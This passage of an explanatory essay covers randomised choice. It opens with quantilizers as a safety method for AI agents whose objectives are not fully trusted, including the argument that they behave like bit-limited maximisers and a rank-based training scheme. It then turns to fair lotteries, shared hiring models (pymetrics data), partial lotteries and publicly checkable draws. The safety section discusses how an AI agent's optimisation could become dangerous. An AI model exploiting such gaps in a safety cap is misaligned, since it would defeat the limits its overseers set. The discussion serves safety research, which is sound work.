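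Designers could apply the cap to whole plans, so that no sequence of steps becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Cohen and colleagues similarly advise developers to measure KL penalties over a whole conversation rather than per token. In their experiment, lengthening the conversations without raising the total KL budget did not make silence less frequent.

This method also restricts what an agent can do. If an agent takes 100 steps and the whole plan can be at most 10 times as likely as in the base distribution, each step can become only about 2.3% more likely on average. Such an agent could pick out one unusually good idea, but it could not do 100 things slightly better than a person would.

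### A maximiser with a few bits

Some critics see a quantilizer as little more than a maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. A random number generator can produce a numbered list of plans drawn from the base distribution. About one in 1,000 will be in the top 0.1%, so a maximiser could identify such a plan with a number of about 10 bits. Conversely, if a plan takes only 10 bits to describe, a program that writes random bits will produce it about once in 1,000 attempts, so a 0.001-quantilizer based on that program could find it too. On this view, a quantilizer is no safer than a powerful AI system that can send only very short messages, and such a system might still be dangerous.

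The comparison is a useful warning about small values of q. A q of one in a million gives the agent about 20 bits of choice, enough to pick the best of a million plans. But the second half of the argument depends on short plans being fairly common in the base distribution, which is true of random programs but much less so of people. A command that starts a dangerous program may be only a few characters long, but a warehouse driver will almost never type it. The objection is stronger when the base is a learned imitator, since Cohen and colleagues found that imitators assign too high a probability to simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

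### Training a quantilizer

Sampling is a practical way to build a quantilizer when q is 0.1 or 0.01, but it takes too much computation when q is very small. Designers may also want a model that acts as a quantilizer without a separate program choosing its actions. In a discussion of risk-averse AI published by the research organisation Forethought, one author said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

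*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a training method that comes close. It replaces an answer's score with its rank among the base model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and adds the usual KL penalty. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the base probability of an answer with rank r by

e^(r/β) / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

With β = 0.1, the best answer becomes about 10 times as likely, the median answer becomes about a fifteenth as likely, and only the top 23% of answers become more likely. With β = 0.01, the best answer becomes about 100 times as likely, and only the top 5% become more likely. The policy is therefore a softer version of a quantilizer with q equal to β. Using ranks also removes the incentive to find an answer with an enormous score, because no answer can rank higher than 1.

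The formula describes the ideal result of training, which a real model will only approximate. Small errors on common answers would hardly matter. But if training accidentally made a one-in-a-million answer 1,000 times as likely, the guarantee would no longer hold, and developers would be unlikely to notice the error in tests of a few thousand answers.

Developers would also have to resist lowering q. Each reduction slightly improves the score and appears to raise the risk only slightly, and a company whose competitors use a smaller q will be under pressure to do the same.

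## Lotteries between people with equal claims

A quantilizer draws at random because its designers do not fully trust its objective. A decision-maker with a perfectly good objective may still have a reason to use chance when several people have a claim to something only one can have. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, have waited equally long and would benefit equally. Tossing a coin will not save more lives than choosing one patient outright, but many people would still think it fairer, and philosophers disagree about why.

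### What a lottery does for the loser

The philosopher John Broome bases his answer on claims. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her as a matter of fairness, for example because she needs or deserves it. If the hospital cared only about total benefit, it could give the kidney to either patient and owe the other nothing. Broome thinks this would override a claim as strong as the recipient's.

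Broome holds that fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he accepts that it is perfectly fair for people with equal claims to all get nothing. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, throwing it away would therefore be fair, but it would leave both claims unmet. A lottery puts the kidney to use and gives each patient the same chance of getting it. Broome calls that chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the loser's claim.

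He extends the idea to unequal claims. If people with equal claims should get equal chances, he finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get none. He therefore favours a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim.

The political theorist Peter Stone gives a rival explanation in *The Luck of the Draw*. He argues that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision, which he calls its "sanitizing effect". A doctor who tosses a coin cannot favour the richer patient or a colleague's cousin. The coin also keeps out good reasons, so a lottery is appropriate only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. Stone claims in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* that every argument for deciding by lot, including arguments from fairness, comes down to this effect.

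The two accounts agree about the equal patients but can differ when one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 49% chance. Broome would give the patient with the weaker claim a nearly equal chance of getting the kidney. Stone's account supports a draw only if the risk of bad reasons, such as prejudice in the estimates, outweighs the loss from ignoring a real difference of two percentage points. An automated system has no relatives to favour, but it can learn other bad reasons from its data.

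### Uncertain scores

Organisations that use machine learning to allocate jobs or medical care usually score everyone and select the highest scorers. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that this is often unfair, partly because the scores are so uncertain.

A model can compare a person only with past people who look similar in the data. In one census dataset that researchers use to practise income prediction, 95% of people have recorded features that fit both high and low earners. Some scores also depend on chance in training. Two equally accurate models may disagree about the same person, and removing somebody else from the training data can radically change her score.

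Even when scores are uncertain, choosing the person with the higher score gives a better result on average than a lottery, as long as the scores are right on average. But when two scores are close, the decision-maker gives up little by drawing lots, and always choosing the higher score may mean treating noise as a real difference in what people deserve.

### Ten employers and one model

Jain and colleagues are also concerned about people who lose repeatedly. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because the same person may then lose many opportunities for no good reason.

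Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and a million qualified people each apply to the same ten employers.

| | One shared model | Ten models with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong rejections per person | 2 | 2 |
| People with at least one wrong rejection | 20% | 89% |
| People whom all ten wrongly reject | 200,000 | 0.1 on average |

The employers make the same number of mistakes whether their errors are independent or they share a model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten employers wrongly reject a given person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. With the shared model, all ten wrongly reject the same 200,000 people.

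Errors that are only partly shared can also do this. If half of each employer's wrong rejections come from a flaw shared by all ten models, every employer will wrongly reject the same 100,000 people.

A lottery can help even when employers share a model. If ten employers use the same model and each gives everyone the model rejects a 10% chance of consideration, a rejected applicant has a 65% chance that at least one of them will consider her. The draws must be independent, because employers who run the same software from the same seed could pass over the same people every time.

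Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in real decisions. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants by how they played online games, covering about 4 million applications to 156 employers. Few of the company's models served more than one employer, but it reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would give about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. This comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others.

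The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell which rejections were mistakes. Some people may have failed repeatedly because they suited few of the jobs. They point out that in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to large American firms, applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to about as often as would be expected if the firms had decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in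 ways that separate employers might all notice.

### Does sharing a model leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the usual argument does not account for competition for jobs. An employer whose favourite candidate has gone elsewhere hires the next one on its list, so rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share a model.

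In the simplest example, two employers each hire one of three candidates. A given candidate misses out under 2 of the 6 possible rankings if the employers share a ranking, and under 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if each has its own, so the chance is one in three either way.

This is a good answer to the claim that shared models cause unemployment. It works less well where institutions can accept everyone above a fixed score, as a lender might, because the number of people accepted by at least one of them then depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

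For jobs, the remaining complaint is about who misses out and for how long. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent model will respond when people gain new skills. But that does little to help someone whom a model marks down for something she can't change. They themselves mention Kyle Behm, who kept failing to get jobs and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition.

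They take more seriously the objection that a shared model learns too little. An employer that never hires anyone the model rejects will not discover which rejections were mistakes. A lottery would give the employer some chance to find out.

Employers could instead switch between models that are equally accurate. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on data about patients competing for places in a hospital programme. They used four methods to produce many models of nearly equal accuracy. Two selections based on these models typically treated about 95% of patients the same way, and 10% to 30% of qualified patients, depending on the method, got no place under any of the models. Two selections drawn at random from all possible selections with the same number of qualified patients agreed on only about 75% of patients. A hospital couldn't draw from that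 larger set directly, because it doesn't know beforehand who is qualified. But the result suggests that switching models is a poor substitute for deliberately giving low-scoring people a chance.

### Passing over a stronger claim

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery sometimes gives a good to someone with a far weaker claim. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the strength of each patient's claim is measured by their chance of surviving with it.

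| Patients' chances of surviving with the kidney | Survival rate if the stronger claim always wins | Survival rate with a weighted lottery | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 75% and 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 99% and 1% | 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

The average loss is the same in the first and last rows, because the patient with a 1% chance of survival rarely wins. Hooker's objection is about the one time in 100 when that patient wins, and somebody who would almost certainly have lived dies as a result.

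Hedden and Raghavan question weighted lotteries more generally. They note that Broome gives no argument for such lotteries beyond finding them plausible, and suggest that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, a lottery with the wrong weights can be worse than none. If the fair chances are 90% and 10%, giving the good to the stronger claimant outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

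Jain, Creel and Wilson respond to Hooker with a partial lottery, which leaves out the strongest and weakest claims. With 400 applicants for 100 places, it might work like this:

1. The 50 highest scorers get places automatically.
2. The next 100 enter a draw for the other 50 places. The organisation draws one person at a time, with probabilities proportional to the scores of those still in the draw.
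3. The remaining 250 get nothing.

They tested a lottery with these proportions on Swiss unemployment records. The aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, as 44% of those in the data were. Choosing the top quarter by score was right 63.3% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small partly because the models were not very accurate. Where a model can reliably separate people near the cutoff, a lottery will reduce accuracy more.

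They also tried using disagreement between models to choose who enters the draw. They trained 11 models on different halves of the data, gave places to people whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter, and held a lottery among those whom only some of the models ranked there. With one type of model, this lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for drawing the same number of people from around the cutoff. In a separate simulation with three or more decision-makers, giving up about 2% of expected utility cut by over 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

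Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, already use partial lotteries, usually with equal chances for all applicants ranked in the middle group. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) shows that this creates new, sudden jumps in an applicant's chance of selection at the edges of the group. In real peer-review data, changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

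They propose that chances rise steadily with the score:

chance = w × score + b, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

A larger w makes the chances rise more steeply with score, and the organisation picks b so that the chances add up to the number of places. Suppose four applicants score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for two places. With w = 2, b is −0.6, and their chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second applicant's score rises to 0.45, b becomes −0.65, and the two middle applicants' chances change only to 25% and 75%.

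### What to tell the losers

People may resent losing something important to chance. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that decision-makers owe the losers a reason to accept the result, and that this requires both equal chances beforehand and a result that could easily have gone the other way. If a hospital gave its last bed to whichever patient had the larger pancreas, nobody would know the winner in advance, but the loser could never have won.

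This condition counts against giving very weak claimants a token chance, because someone with a 1% chance could not easily have won. It also counts against some decisions made without a lottery. For example, an applicant who loses by 0.49 to 0.51 at every employer hears each time that she was less suitable, which may be false.

Chance is also the wrong method where people are not competing for anything. Jain, Creel and Wilson give the example of criminal trials, where a court has to judge each defendant on the evidence and not in comparison with others.

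### A draw that outsiders can check

A hidden draw lets an official favour a friend and blame chance. If the friend has a 5% chance of a place in each draw, an official who secretly repeats the draw up to 100 times has a more than 99% chance of getting the friend a place. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the seed beforehand would not prevent this, because the official could try 100 seeds first and publish the hash of one that selects the friend.

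A public lottery can prevent this because, unlike a guard's schedule, it has no opponent to surprise. The organisation can take these steps:

1. It publishes the rule, including who is eligible, how it sets each person's chance, and how it will turn a random number into a result.
2. It closes the list of eligible people and publishes it with everyone's number and chance, using codes instead of names where privacy matters.
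3. It names a future public event that will supply the random number, such as a particular national lottery draw.
4. After the event, it applies the rule once, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Suppose five people with equal chances are numbered 0 to 4, and the winner is the person whose number is the remainder when the public number is divided by 5. If the public number is 48,217, person 2 wins. If an official saw that number and then added a sixth name, the divisor would become 6 and person 1 would win, so the list has to close before anyone knows the number.

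These checks cover the draw but not the scores that determine who enters it and their chances of selection, so somebody also has to audit the model. In the pymetrics data, overall recommendation rates for each racial group passed the usual American test for discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11% failed it for Black applicants.
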